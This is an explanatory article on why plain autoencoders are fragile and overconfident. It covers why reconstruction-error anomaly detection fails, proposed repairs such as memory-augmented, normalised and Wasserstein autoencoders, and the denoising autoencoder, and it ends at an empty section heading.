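# Fragility and overconfidence in autoencoders, and what variational autoencoders changed

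## How an autoencoder works and what fragile and overconfident mean

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. Training an autoencoder requires no labels because the correct output is the input itself. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, traces the design to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986 and lists its typical uses as reducing the size of data, classifying it, removing noise and spotting anomalies.

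A plain autoencoder has two weaknesses. A small change in the input can greatly change the short list of numbers that encodes it, and nothing in the output shows when a reconstruction is doubtful. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (Miani, Warburg and colleagues, 2022) opens with both weaknesses as the reason for its new design. Several earlier designs had already addressed one or both, including the variational autoencoder of 2013, which replaces the single list with a probability distribution over lists. The two weaknesses are easy to confuse, but fixing one may not fix the other.

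### Encoder, code and decoder

The first half of the network, the encoder $f$, turns the input $x$ into the short list, called the code, $z = f(x)$. The second half, the decoder $g$, turns the code into a reconstruction of the input, $\hat{x} = g(z)$. The space of codes is called the latent space. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical form, in which the encoder multiplies the input by a table of weights, adds an offset and passes the result through a curve that squashes large values. The decoder applies similar steps to the code, with or without the squashing, to produce the reconstruction.

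Suppose a toy autoencoder, without offsets or squashing, encodes pairs of numbers that lie along the line from (0, 0) to (6, 8) as a single number, the code. The encoder computes $z = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Before training, the decoder returns $(0.5z,\ 0.5z)$, so the input (3, 4) gets the code 5 and comes back as (2.5, 2.5). The usual measure of the gap between input and output, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences, which here is $0.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 2.5$.

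Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower this error. If the encoder stays fixed, one gradient step of size 0.01 moves the decoder's weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.65. The reconstruction becomes (2.75, 3.25) and the error drops to 0.625. Each further step on the same input halves the remaining gap between the reconstruction and the input, so the weights approach 0.6 and 0.8, which reconstruct the input exactly. Training a real network adjusts far more weights, changes the encoder and decoder together, and averages the error over a whole training set.

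The finished toy network rebuilds every point on the line perfectly. It encodes a point off the line, such as (3, 5), as 5.8 and decodes that to (3.48, 4.64), the nearest point on the line. The error, 0.36, is the squared distance from the input to the line.

### The bottleneck, and copying without one

The toy network takes in two numbers but passes only one through its middle. This bottleneck forces the network to learn something about the data. If the code had two numbers, the encoder could double each entry and the decoder could halve it. The network would then reproduce every input in the plane perfectly, but its weights would contain no information about the line on which the data lie. Vincent and colleagues point out that any invertible weight matrix allows this kind of copying. A squashing function in the encoder does not prevent it, because small enough weights keep the signal in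 the nearly straight part of the curve. Vincent and colleagues also show that lowering the reconstruction error raises a lower bound on the information that the code carries about the input. Copying trivially maximises that information, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the code is useful.

An autoencoder with a narrow code can still memorize its training data. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) note in a survey of the field that even a code of one number can fail if the encoder and decoder are powerful enough. The encoder can assign each training image an index (1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on), and the decoder can store the images. The training error would then be close to zero, but a code between two indices, such as 17.4, would have no particular meaning.

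Most experiments on these questions use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), which reconstructs how LeCun, Cortes and Burges made the set in the 1990s, reports that the writers were Census Bureau employees and high school students. Each digit is centred in a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so an image is a list of 784 numbers, which experimenters often rescale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Researchers have used MNIST as a benchmark for decades, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, reports a widely held view that it is now too easy for research. Because the digits are easy, failure on MNIST is stronger evidence about a method than success, which may not carry over to photographs.

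Michelucci ran the digits through bottlenecks of different widths. With a code of 16 numbers, the reconstructions were imperfect but nearly always legible, and with 64 they were much better. With 8, a 4 came back as a 9 and a 2 came back as something like a 3. The output included no indication that the false 9 was less trustworthy than the other reconstructions.

### How far codes and outputs move

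Sixteen numbers can stand in for 784 pixel values, which suggests that digits fill very little of the space of possible images. A 28 by 28 grid with 256 shades of grey allows about $10^{1888}$ different images, and almost all of them look like static. As an image of a 1 is slowly tilted, it traces a curve through the 784-dimensional space, and the angle alone determines its position on the curve. If thickness and slant vary as well, the curve becomes a curved sheet of a few dimensions. The manifold assumption is that real data lie close to such a sheet, called the data manifold. In the toy example, the manifold is the line. Vincent and colleagues suggest reading the code as a set of coordinates on the manifold, so a good encoder should respond to movement along the sheet and ignore movement off it.

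The Jacobian measures the response. It is a table with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number, giving the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. The toy encoder's Jacobian is (0.6, 0.8) everywhere, so raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises the code by 0.08. With a squashing curve, the Jacobian varies with the input. For example, suppose an encoder takes one number $x$ and returns $z = s(20x - 10)$, where $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the common S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Moving $x$ from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the code from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving $x$ from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the code by only about 0.0002. Miani and colleagues are describing this behaviour when they write that small changes to the data sometimes give a large change in the code, "and sometimes not".

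A model is fragile when a small change to its input or code greatly changes its code or output. Either the encoder or the decoder can cause this. In a plain autoencoder, the codes of the training data may form separate clusters, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, and a code from the empty space between them decodes to nothing meaningful. A small change in the code can therefore change the output from a recognizable digit to a blur.

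A network can be steady under random noise but fragile under a deliberate search for the worst small change. Suppose one number in the code responds to each of the 784 pixels at a rate of 0.1, up for some and down for others. If random noise shifts every pixel up or down by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel out, and the number typically moves by about 0.028. Someone who knows the Jacobian can choose the direction of each shift so that all the effects add up, which moves the number by 0.784, or 28 times as far.

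Making codes move less does not always repair fragility. An encoder that gives every input the same code is perfectly stable but useless. The scale of the code is also arbitrary. If the encoder divides every code by ten and the decoder multiplies it by ten before decoding, the encoder's Jacobian shrinks tenfold while every reconstruction stays the same. To repair fragility, a method must therefore make codes move less relative to the distances between the codes of different inputs, or make reconstructions move less, while preserving the ability to tell inputs apart. Evidence from worst-case input changes should count for more than evidence from random ones.

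### What certainty a plain autoencoder implies

A model is overconfident if its stated or implied uncertainty is lower than its errors warrant. The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which still returns an answer for a picture of a pizza. A classifier usually gives a probability with its answer, which can be checked against the facts. A plain autoencoder gives only one code for each input and one reconstruction for each code. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) says it "does not naturally express uncertainty", so we must work out what uncertainty its output implies before we can call it overconfident.

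The answer comes from connecting the squared error to probability density. A quantity that can take any value on a scale has zero probability of taking one exact value, so we use density, which is the probability of landing in a narrow interval divided by the interval's width. The standard normal distribution, the bell curve with centre 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1, has a density of about 0.40 at its centre and 0.05 at 2. The probability of landing between 0 and 0.01 is therefore about 0.004. A density can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a spread of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre.

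Now read the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as the centre of a bell curve, or Gaussian, over possible inputs, with the same spread $\sigma$ for each of the $D$ pixels. The density of the true input under this curve is

$$p(x \mid z) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-D/2}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\ln p(x \mid z) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

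The numerator on the right is the squared error, and everything else is constant once $\sigma$ is fixed. With $\sigma = 1$, the second term is about 720 for every MNIST image. Minimising squared error is therefore the same as maximising the density of the data under a Gaussian with a fixed spread. In *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) use this derivation to criticise models trained on squared error alone. They argue that the loss represents the uncertainty of a prediction badly because it assumes one particular, constant variance, $\sigma^2$.

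Training with squared error does not determine the constant $\sigma$, because any fixed value leads to the same best weights. The usual convention of $\sigma = 1$, taken literally on pixels that run from 0 to 1, would make the model far too unsure, with a spread as wide as the range from black to white. A fairer reading uses the best single value, which Rybkin and colleagues show is the square root of the average squared error per pixel. If that average is 0.01, the spread is 0.1 for every image. For an image that the network rebuilds with a typical error of 0.3 per pixel, this is a third of what it should be. For an image with a typical error of 0.05, it is twice what it should be. The criticism of the plain autoencoder is therefore that it implies the same certainty for every input, familiar or not, which makes it overconfident wherever its errors are larger than average.

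Some autoencoders, including Michelucci's, train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which treats each reconstructed pixel value as the probability that the pixel is white. The implied uncertainty then varies only with brightness, from greatest at mid-grey to zero at pure black or white. A 4 wrongly reconstructed as a crisp 9 therefore implies more certainty than one reconstructed as a blurred 4.

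A model is calibrated, rather than overconfident, when its uncertainty estimates match the size or frequency of its errors. For example, if it predicts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each pixel, about 68 per cent of pixels should fall within 0.1 of their reconstructed values and about 95 per cent within 0.2.

One can put a price on a mismatch with the KL divergence, which also plays a large part in the training of variational autoencoders. It measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over outcomes drawn from $p$:

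$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\ln \frac{p}{q}\right].$$

If a coin is fair and $q$ gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and never negative. It is not a true distance, because swapping the distributions changes the result. If the coin really lands heads nine times in ten and $q$ gives heads a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If a pixel's errors have a spread of 0.3 and the model gives a spread of 0.1, the divergence of the model's curve from the real one is about 2.9. If the errors have a spread of 0.1 and the model gives 0.3, it is about 0.65. Making the spread three times too small therefore produces more than four times as much divergence as making it three times too large, so this measure penalizes overconfidence more than excessive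 caution.

Replacing the convention $\sigma = 1$ with the best single spread improves calibration on average, but a repair requires more. The stated uncertainty must also rise and fall with the error from one input to the next, and widen on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. An obvious step is to have the decoder output a spread with each reconstruction, which Miani's thesis presents as an option alongside the fixed spread. This can produce a repair but does not guarantee one, because training can only fit the spread where there are data.

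Reconstruction error is a rougher warning sign that works without a stated spread. Anyone who has the input can compute it and distrust the cases where it is large. But the error can also be small for inputs unlike the training data. The toy network's training data stopped at (6, 8), yet it encodes (300, 400) as 500 and reconstructs it without any error. Trained image models can also reconstruct meaningless pictures almost perfectly.

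## A plain autoencoder reconstructs meaningless digits almost perfectly

Engineers often use autoencoders to detect anomalies. They train the network only on normal examples, such as X-rays of healthy lungs or pictures of undamaged parts, and flag any new input whose reconstruction error is above some threshold. This works only if the network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) tested that assumption in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*. They looked for inputs that were unlike all the training data but that the network reconstructed at least as well as its best-reconstructed training example. They proved that such inputs exist for linear autoencoders and found some for networks trained on MNIST digits.

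### What training leaves open

The training loss depends on the decoder's output only at the codes of the training examples. If the codes of the 0s and the 1s form two separate clusters, the loss does not constrain what the decoder outputs for codes in the gap between them. The output there depends on the random starting weights and on how the network interpolates between the clusters.

The positions of the training codes are also partly arbitrary. Take any invertible function $h$ on the latent space, apply it after the encoder $f$, and undo it before the decoder $g$. The new reconstruction is

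$$g(h^{-1}(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)),$$

so every output stays the same, and so does the loss. Suppose three images have the codes 1, 2 and 3. If $h$ cubes each code, they become 1, 8 and 27, and the new decoder takes the cube root before doing anything else. The middle image used to be equally far from the other two. Now it is 7 away from one and 19 from the other, although the autoencoder behaves exactly as before.

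Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, made this argument about the variational autoencoder, whose codes must follow a standard normal distribution. Hauberg rotated each code around the origin by an angle that depended on its distance from the origin. This preserves the normal distribution but changes the distances between codes. Hauberg concluded that these distances, and straight lines between codes, are "effectively arbitrary". A plain autoencoder has no required distribution, so its codes are even less constrained.

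The arrangement of codes varies in practice, even though a real network cannot represent every possible $h$ and training may favour some arrangements over others. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same model from scratch more than once on measurements of gene activity in cells. Each run produced similar clusters, but the distances between the clusters changed considerably. They also proved that relabelling does not change a different kind of distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface formed by the decoder's outputs. In the cubing example, the path from the first image to the third passes through the same images under either set of labels, so its length is the same. The proof assumes that no two codes decode to the same output and that the retrained models share one output surface.

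Relabelling therefore makes any alarm based on distances between codes less reliable. It does not affect reconstruction error, because the reconstructions do not change. Reconstruction error fails as an alarm for another reason, which is easiest to see in a linear network.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older compression method, finds the $d$ perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and keeps only each input's coordinates along them. For data centred on zero, let the columns of a matrix $V$ be these directions, each with length one. An input $x$, written as a row of numbers, has the code $xV$ and the reconstruction $xVV^\top$. Because the unit-length columns are perpendicular, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged.

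Now choose any $d$ numbers $c$ and build the input $a = cV^\top$. Its reconstruction is

$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a,$$

so the error is zero whatever $c$ is. The training set is finite and $c$ can be as large as we like, so some of these inputs are farther from every training example than any distance we care to name. Bouman and Heskes take the core of this argument from a 1988 paper by Bourlard and Kamp.

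A linear autoencoder gives the same result. At its best weights, the encoder is $VC$ and the decoder is $C^{-1}V^\top$, where $C$ is an invertible matrix that only relabels the codes. $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel, which leaves $xVV^\top$ again. Adding offsets to the network moves the plane of perfect reconstruction but leaves it unbounded. Bouman and Heskes show that the best offsets subtract the average of the training data before encoding and add it back after decoding.

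The toy network that rebuilt (300, 400) without error was an example of this. An even simpler network shows that a point far from the training data can have a lower error than one much closer. Suppose the training data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the encoder computes $z = (x_1+x_2)/2$, and the decoder returns $(z, z)$. The network reconstructs the distant point (100, 100) exactly, with an error of 0. It reconstructs the much closer point (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of $(0.5^2+0.5^2)/2 = 0.25$.

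Most modern networks are not linear because they use units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. With a ReLU on the code, the small example becomes $z = \max(0, (x_1+x_2)/2)$, which removes the failure only for points whose code would have been negative. The point (100, 100) still has an error of 0, but (−100, −100) now has the code 0 and is reconstructed as (0, 0), with a mean squared error of 10,000.

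Larger ReLU networks behave similarly because they are built from linear pieces. Along a straight path away from the data, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, after which the output changes at a constant rate. If the output equals the input at that point and changes at exactly the same rate, the reconstruction stays perfect at any distance. If the rates differ slightly, the error grows slowly. For example, if the output falls behind the input by one per cent of the distance travelled, the squared error is 0.01 at a distance of 10 and 1 at a distance of 100. Exact matches are not guaranteed, so for non-linear networks Bouman and Heskes prove the failure only for data on a diagonal line and rely on experiments for other cases.

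The first experiments used pairs of numbers, which could be plotted. One network compressed each of 100 points from a single round cluster into one number, then reconstructed the point from it. The network also reconstructed points in a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. Data scattered around a parabola gave the same result, even with a much larger network. When the data formed two clusters, the network also accurately reconstructed some points in the empty space between them.

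Networks with S-shaped sigmoid units extrapolate differently. Each sigmoid levels off at 0 or 1, so an output layer that sums a fixed number of them with fixed weights has a limited range of values. An input far enough away must therefore have a large error. In the tests with one cluster, the region of low error ended where the data did. With two clusters, however, a band of low error appeared between them, where the sigmoids for the two clusters overlapped. Many points in the band had a lower error than much of the normal data, though none had a lower error than all of it. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, because the gradients used to adjust the weights shrink as they pass back through the layers.

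### Searching the latent space for a false digit

MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible distance between two images is 28, from all black to all white. No image can be as remote as (100, 100). The autoencoder that Bouman and Heskes trained on MNIST also had sigmoids in its last layer, which kept its outputs between 0 and 1. The relevant test for such a network is whether it reconstructs meaningless images whose pixel values lie in that same range.

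The network was convolutional, so it slid small filters across the image instead of giving each pixel its own weights. It had two convolutional layers on either side of a two-number code, and every convolutional layer except the last used ReLUs. In the first experiment, the normal digits were 4, 5 and 7. After training, Bouman and Heskes laid a grid over this two-dimensional latent space and decoded every point on it into an image. They passed each image through the whole autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error.

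The autoencoder had a patch of very low error around the code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the area containing the training digits' codes. The image decoded from that point shares some strokes with the training digits but is not a 4, a 5 or a 7. Its reconstruction error was 0.014. The best-reconstructed normal digit had an error of 8.47, about 600 times as large, so any threshold that flagged the false digit would also flag every normal one.

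The same search on a network trained on 0s and 1s found the lowest error in a tiny area where the codes of the two digits meet. The image from that area mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed normal digit. This network had interpolated between two groups of training codes, whereas the first had extrapolated beyond its training codes.

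Bouman and Heskes define the error as an average over pixels, but these figures must be sums, because an average of squared differences between values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. Dividing by 784 pixels and taking the square root gives a typical error per pixel of about 0.10 for 8.47 and about 0.004 for 0.014. The comparison between the false digit and the real ones is the same either way.

The search favours low errors because every candidate image came out of the decoder, so the network could rebuild it perfectly if the encoder recovered the code it came from. A real handwritten digit has quirks that two numbers cannot describe, so some error is unavoidable. The experiment therefore shows that such inputs exist and that someone who has the network can find them, but not how often they would turn up by chance. Low error outside the training codes can also be harmless. At the edge of the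 cluster of 1s, Bouman and Heskes found a patch that decoded to a steeply slanted 1, which a user would probably want the network to accept.

The failure appeared in some runs but not others, depending on which digits Bouman and Heskes chose as normal and on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and returned after the next. They do not report how many runs were affected. A user may not notice the failure, because a network that has it can look as good on normal data as one that doesn't.

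They advise users to search for such inputs before relying on a network. Searching a grid is practical only for very short codes. With 100 values for each number, a code of two numbers needs 10,000 points and a code of 16 needs $10^{32}$. For longer codes, they suggest guiding the search with gradients, but they did not try this on MNIST.

### Real inputs that the alarm misses

False digits found by deliberate search would matter less if reconstruction error detected the anomalies people encounter in practice. A common measure of detection is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

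In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits. Its AUC was 0.866, so a design that can reconstruct a meaningless image almost perfectly can still detect unfamiliar real digits fairly well on average. The results varied widely between digits, however. The 8s had large errors and were easy to detect, while the 1s had small errors even though the network had never trained on them.

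Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, had found the same weakness in a broader test. They trained an autoencoder on nine of the ten digits, used the tenth as the anomaly, and repeated this for every digit. The average AUC was 0.677. With 1 as the anomaly, it was 0.131, so an unfamiliar 1 had a lower reconstruction error than a familiar digit about 87 per cent of the time. For 7 and 9, detection was barely better than guessing. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network can assemble these digits from parts of the others. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

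Autoencoders trained on complicated images have particular trouble flagging simple ones as unusual. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Its AUC for telling these photographs from other images was 0.175 for photographs of house numbers and 0.006 for images of a single uniform grey, which means that almost every grey image was scored as more normal than the CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUC for random noise was a perfect 1.0, so a test on noise alone would have been very misleading.

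Longer training can make an autoencoder worse at detecting anomalies. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large particle detectors at CERN, tried using autoencoders to detect new physics. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), it trained a network on simulated jets, or sprays of particles, from the decay of top quarks. The anomalies were simulated jets that contained invisible dark matter. The AUC rose early in training, then fell back to about 0.5 even as the reconstruction error on ordinary jets kept improving. The network had become better at rebuilding all jets, including the ones it was supposed to flag. A physicist searching for unknown particles has no examples of them, so could not have used the AUC to decide when to stop training.

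### Narrower codes, stored examples and densities

The simplest proposed fix is to shorten the code. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) proved that an autoencoder cannot learn to copy every input if its code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layers on either side. They argue that the ideal code has just enough room for the information in normal images and none for signs of disease. On one set of chest X-rays, cutting the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUC from 0.605 to 0.729.

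The proof does not rule out the failure that Bouman and Heskes describe. The diagonal example compresses two numbers into one, so it cannot copy every input either, but it still copies every point on an infinite line. The network that rebuilt the false digit also had a code of only two numbers. In the CMS study, shrinking the code from six numbers to two made no difference.

A code can also be too short. Cai and colleagues got their best result on one set of brain scans, an AUC of 0.871, with a code of 32 numbers. The AUC fell to 0.708 with 4 numbers and to 0.366 with one. Yamaç and colleagues improved their digit alarm from 0.866 to 0.893 by lengthening the code from two numbers to nine. They attribute this to a short code keeping what the normal groups have in common and discarding what is specific to each, so that normal inputs start to look anomalous. The right length therefore depends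 on the data, and *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, notes that researchers still choose it by looking at test results. In real use, the anomalies needed for such a test may not be available.

Another approach is to restrict what the decoder can receive. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) added a memory of typical codes, which the network learns during training. They used 100 codes for MNIST. The network compares an input's code with every stored code, weights each stored code by similarity, and passes the weighted average to the decoder in place of the original code. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the average can't fall outside the range of the stored codes, which prevents extrapolation. If the diagonal example had a memory containing only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the decoder could never receive a code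 above 0.8, so (100, 100) would come back as (0.8, 0.8) at most.

Interpolation is harder to prevent, since an average of the codes for a 0 and a 1 may fall in the gap between them. Gong and colleagues recognized that a complex mixture of many stored codes could rebuild an anomaly, so they set small weights to zero and trained the network to use few codes at a time. This restriction may also make the network rebuild unusual but normal inputs badly. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a plain autoencoder with a 16-number code had an AUC of 0.675 on the same chest X-rays, and an autoencoder with the memory had 0.696. On one set of brain scans, the memory lowered the AUC from 0.826 to 0.639. A plain autoencoder with the best code length did at least as well as the one with the memory on all four datasets.

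One can also examine the code itself. In 2018, Zong and colleagues proposed fitting a mixture of bell curves to the codes of normal data and distrusting inputs whose codes fall where the density is low. In the diagonal example, this would catch (100, 100), whose code is 100, while all the normal codes lie between 0 and 1. It would miss (1, 0), whose code is an ordinary 0.5, but the reconstruction error catches that input. Combining the two scores is therefore sensible in principle, but the method of Zong and colleagues had an average AUC of only 0.423 in the missing-digit test by Yoon and colleagues.

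Relabelling is one reason to be wary of such densities. Suppose the normal codes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so all are equally typical. Cubing them turns 0.1 into 0.001 and 0.9 into 0.729, and the density at the first is then about 80 times the density at the second. The reconstructions have not changed, but one normal input now seems far more typical than the other. An anomaly can also share a code with normal data, because many inputs lead to each code. The mixture of a 0 and a 1 came from the border where the codes of the two digits meet. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the latent space do not always reveal an anomaly.

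### Raising the error where there are no data

None of these repairs changes the basic asymmetry of training, which lowers the error on normal inputs and does nothing to keep it high elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues addressed this directly with the normalised autoencoder. They turned the reconstruction error $E(x)$ into a probability density over inputs,

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\Omega},$$

where $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ is whatever number makes the total probability equal to one. A low error now means a high density. Because the total is fixed, the model cannot give a high density to everything, and raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere.

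The diagonal example violates this condition because its error is zero along an infinite line, which makes $\Omega$ infinite. If the decoder instead returned $(0.9z,\ 0.9z)$, the point (1, 1) would have a mean squared error of 0.01, while (100, 100) would come back as (90, 90) with an error of 100. The network loses a little accuracy on normal data in exchange for an error that grows with distance from the origin.

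Nobody can compute $\Omega$ exactly for a real network, so Yoon and colleagues maximise the density of the training data by a method that needs only samples from the model. Each training step lowers the reconstruction error on real examples and raises it on inputs to which the model currently assigns high probability. To find those inputs, the method starts a random walk that drifts towards lower error. If the network can reconstruct a meaningless image, the walk should eventually reach it, and training will then raise its error.

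This raised the average AUC in the missing-digit test from 0.677 to 0.955, and the AUC for the digit 1 from 0.131 to 0.919. For the network trained on photographs, the AUC rose to 0.920 for house numbers and 0.963 for uniform grey. These were the best results of any repair in that comparison, but they depended on where the random walks began. Yoon and colleagues started them from images produced by the decoder, where false reconstructions are likely to be. With two standard ways of choosing the starting point, the average AUC was 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than a plain autoencoder's. Yoon and colleagues also tuned the models with a separate set of outliers, so the tests did not fully match the situation of a user who has none.

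The method worked less well on the CMS physicists' jets, where the errors on both real and generated examples grew without limit. A modified loss prevented that, but after about 4,000 epochs the AUC began to fall because the network had again learned to reconstruct inputs outside the training data. The loss stayed close to zero throughout, so it did not show the decline.

The CMS team did find a warning sign that can be measured without any anomalies. The Wasserstein distance between the training jets and the model's own samples rose just as the AUC began to fall. This is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to turn into the other. When the team trained the network to minimise this distance directly, training was stable and the network detected anomalies at least as well as any earlier version. Training took up to ten times as long, although the finished network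 ran at normal speed. Each jet consisted of only eight numbers, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would handle images.

Yamaç and colleagues damage normal images in controlled ways instead of using random walks. They train the network to output something close to the clean original and far from the damaged copy. On the digits 4, 5 and 7, this training alone raised the score only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.897. Their full method, which adds a second autoencoder that works on the codes of the first, reached 0.929.

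The gain was much larger on photographs. The autoencoders trained on sharp, clean pictures and were tested on whether their error rose for pictures with noise, blur, rain or underwater haze. A plain autoencoder had an average AUC of 0.504 across 16 tests, no better than guessing, and the new training raised it to 0.929. Some of the damage in the tests resembled the damage used in training. But the training included no rain or underwater pictures, and the AUC still rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater pictures. The mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of damage sampled in training, so it does not extend to those two results.

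Reconstruction error can have a high AUC without being a calibrated measure of doubt, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every error by a thousand leaves it unchanged. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) include reconstruction error among eight anomaly detectors for AI agents that learn by trial and error, and they warn users not to read it as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. Converting the error into such a probability would require examples of the anomalies and an estimate of how common they are, and people usually turn to an autoencoder because they have neither.

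## The denoising autoencoder of 2008: training on damaged inputs

A simpler and much older way to change what an autoencoder learns is to damage each training input and train the network to reconstruct the clean original. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) used this method to learn codes that would help a classifier, rather than to detect anomalies or measure doubt. Their hypothesis, which concerned fragility and not overconfidence, was that a good code should hardly change when part of the input is missing, much as people can recognise a half-hidden object.

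### Damage, encode, decode, compare

Each training step starts with a clean input $x$, such as an MNIST digit of 784 pixels. The program picks a fixed share of the pixels at random and sets them to 0. With a share of 25 per cent, it zeroes 196 pixels. Most pixels in a digit are black already, so the real damage is to the strokes. The network encodes and decodes the damaged copy $\tilde{x}$ as usual, but the loss compares the result with the clean input, which the encoder never received:

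$$\text{loss} = L\big(x,\; g(f(\tilde{x}))\big).$$

The next time the same digit comes up, the program damages it in a new way. After training, the network encodes undamaged inputs.

In their longer paper of 2010, Vincent and colleagues compared three kinds of damage. Besides zeroing pixels, they tried Gaussian noise, which adds a random number from a bell curve to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets the chosen pixels to 0 or 1 by a coin flip. They also tried a loss that weights errors on the damaged pixels more heavily, or includes only those errors. As they acknowledge, LeCun had trained networks on nearly the same task in 1987 to find out how many patterns a network could store and recall, but using the task to learn codes was new.

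### Why copying no longer works

A plain autoencoder with a wide code can reach zero error by copying its input, but a denoising autoencoder that does this also copies the damage. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every pixel of a digit, the squared error from copying, summed over the 784 pixels, averages 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. To do better, the network has to use something it has learned about digits.

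Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, and the damage turns (0.8, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). Copying the damaged input gives a squared error of 0.64. A network that returns the larger of the two values in both places makes no error on this pair or on undamaged pairs, but it can do this only because it has learned a regularity in the data. Since copying no longer gives the lowest error, the code doesn't have to be narrow. In most of the 2008 experiments on images of 784 pixels, the best first layer was wider than the input, typically with 2,000 units.

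Damage also changes which features are worth keeping when the code is narrow. Suppose that in a set of five-pixel images, four pixels rise and fall together, each with a variance of 1, and the fifth varies independently with a variance of 9. A plain linear autoencoder with a one-number code stores the fifth pixel, because that leaves an error of 4, whereas storing the shared pattern would leave an error of 9. If the network instead has to predict one hidden pixel at a time, storing the fifth pixel is useless because the others contain no information about it, but any of the four linked pixels can be restored from the other three. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, proved a general version of this for linear networks. In their model, a hidden signal runs through all the inputs, and some inputs are much noisier than others. Under suitable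 conditions, a network trained to fill in missing inputs finds the signal once the number of examples is a large enough multiple of the number of inputs, while PCA fails at any fixed multiple. Their analysis also predicts that hiding different inputs each time an example comes up reduces the number of examples needed.

The amount of damage matters because copying the input becomes nearly optimal again as Gaussian noise shrinks. Vincent and colleagues found that at low noise, individual units responded to mostly shapeless patterns, like those in a plain autoencoder. At higher noise, many units responded to edges in photographs or pen strokes in digits. Penalising large weights, a standard way to make networks smoother, did not produce edge detectors at any strength they tried.

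Denoising can also affect how the codes are arranged. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, made five clusters of random sequences of 0s and 1s and trained an autoencoder to encode each sequence as two numbers. It reconstructed every sequence perfectly but mixed the clusters in the latent space. They then trained the same network on sequences in which each digit had a 20 per cent chance of being flipped. It still reconstructed clean sequences perfectly, and the clusters stayed apart.

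Their explanation is that a damaged sequence could have come from any of several similar originals, so the decoder has to give some probability to each. This is easier if the originals have neighbouring codes. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the decoder's output can change as the code changes. Without that limit, the relabelling argument still applies, because any relabelling of the codes cancels out on damaged inputs just as it does on clean ones. Denoising therefore makes the layout of codes less arbitrary only if the decoder is also restricted in some way. Their networks also had to match the codes to a fixed distribution, which the 2008 design did not require.

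### Pushing points back to the manifold

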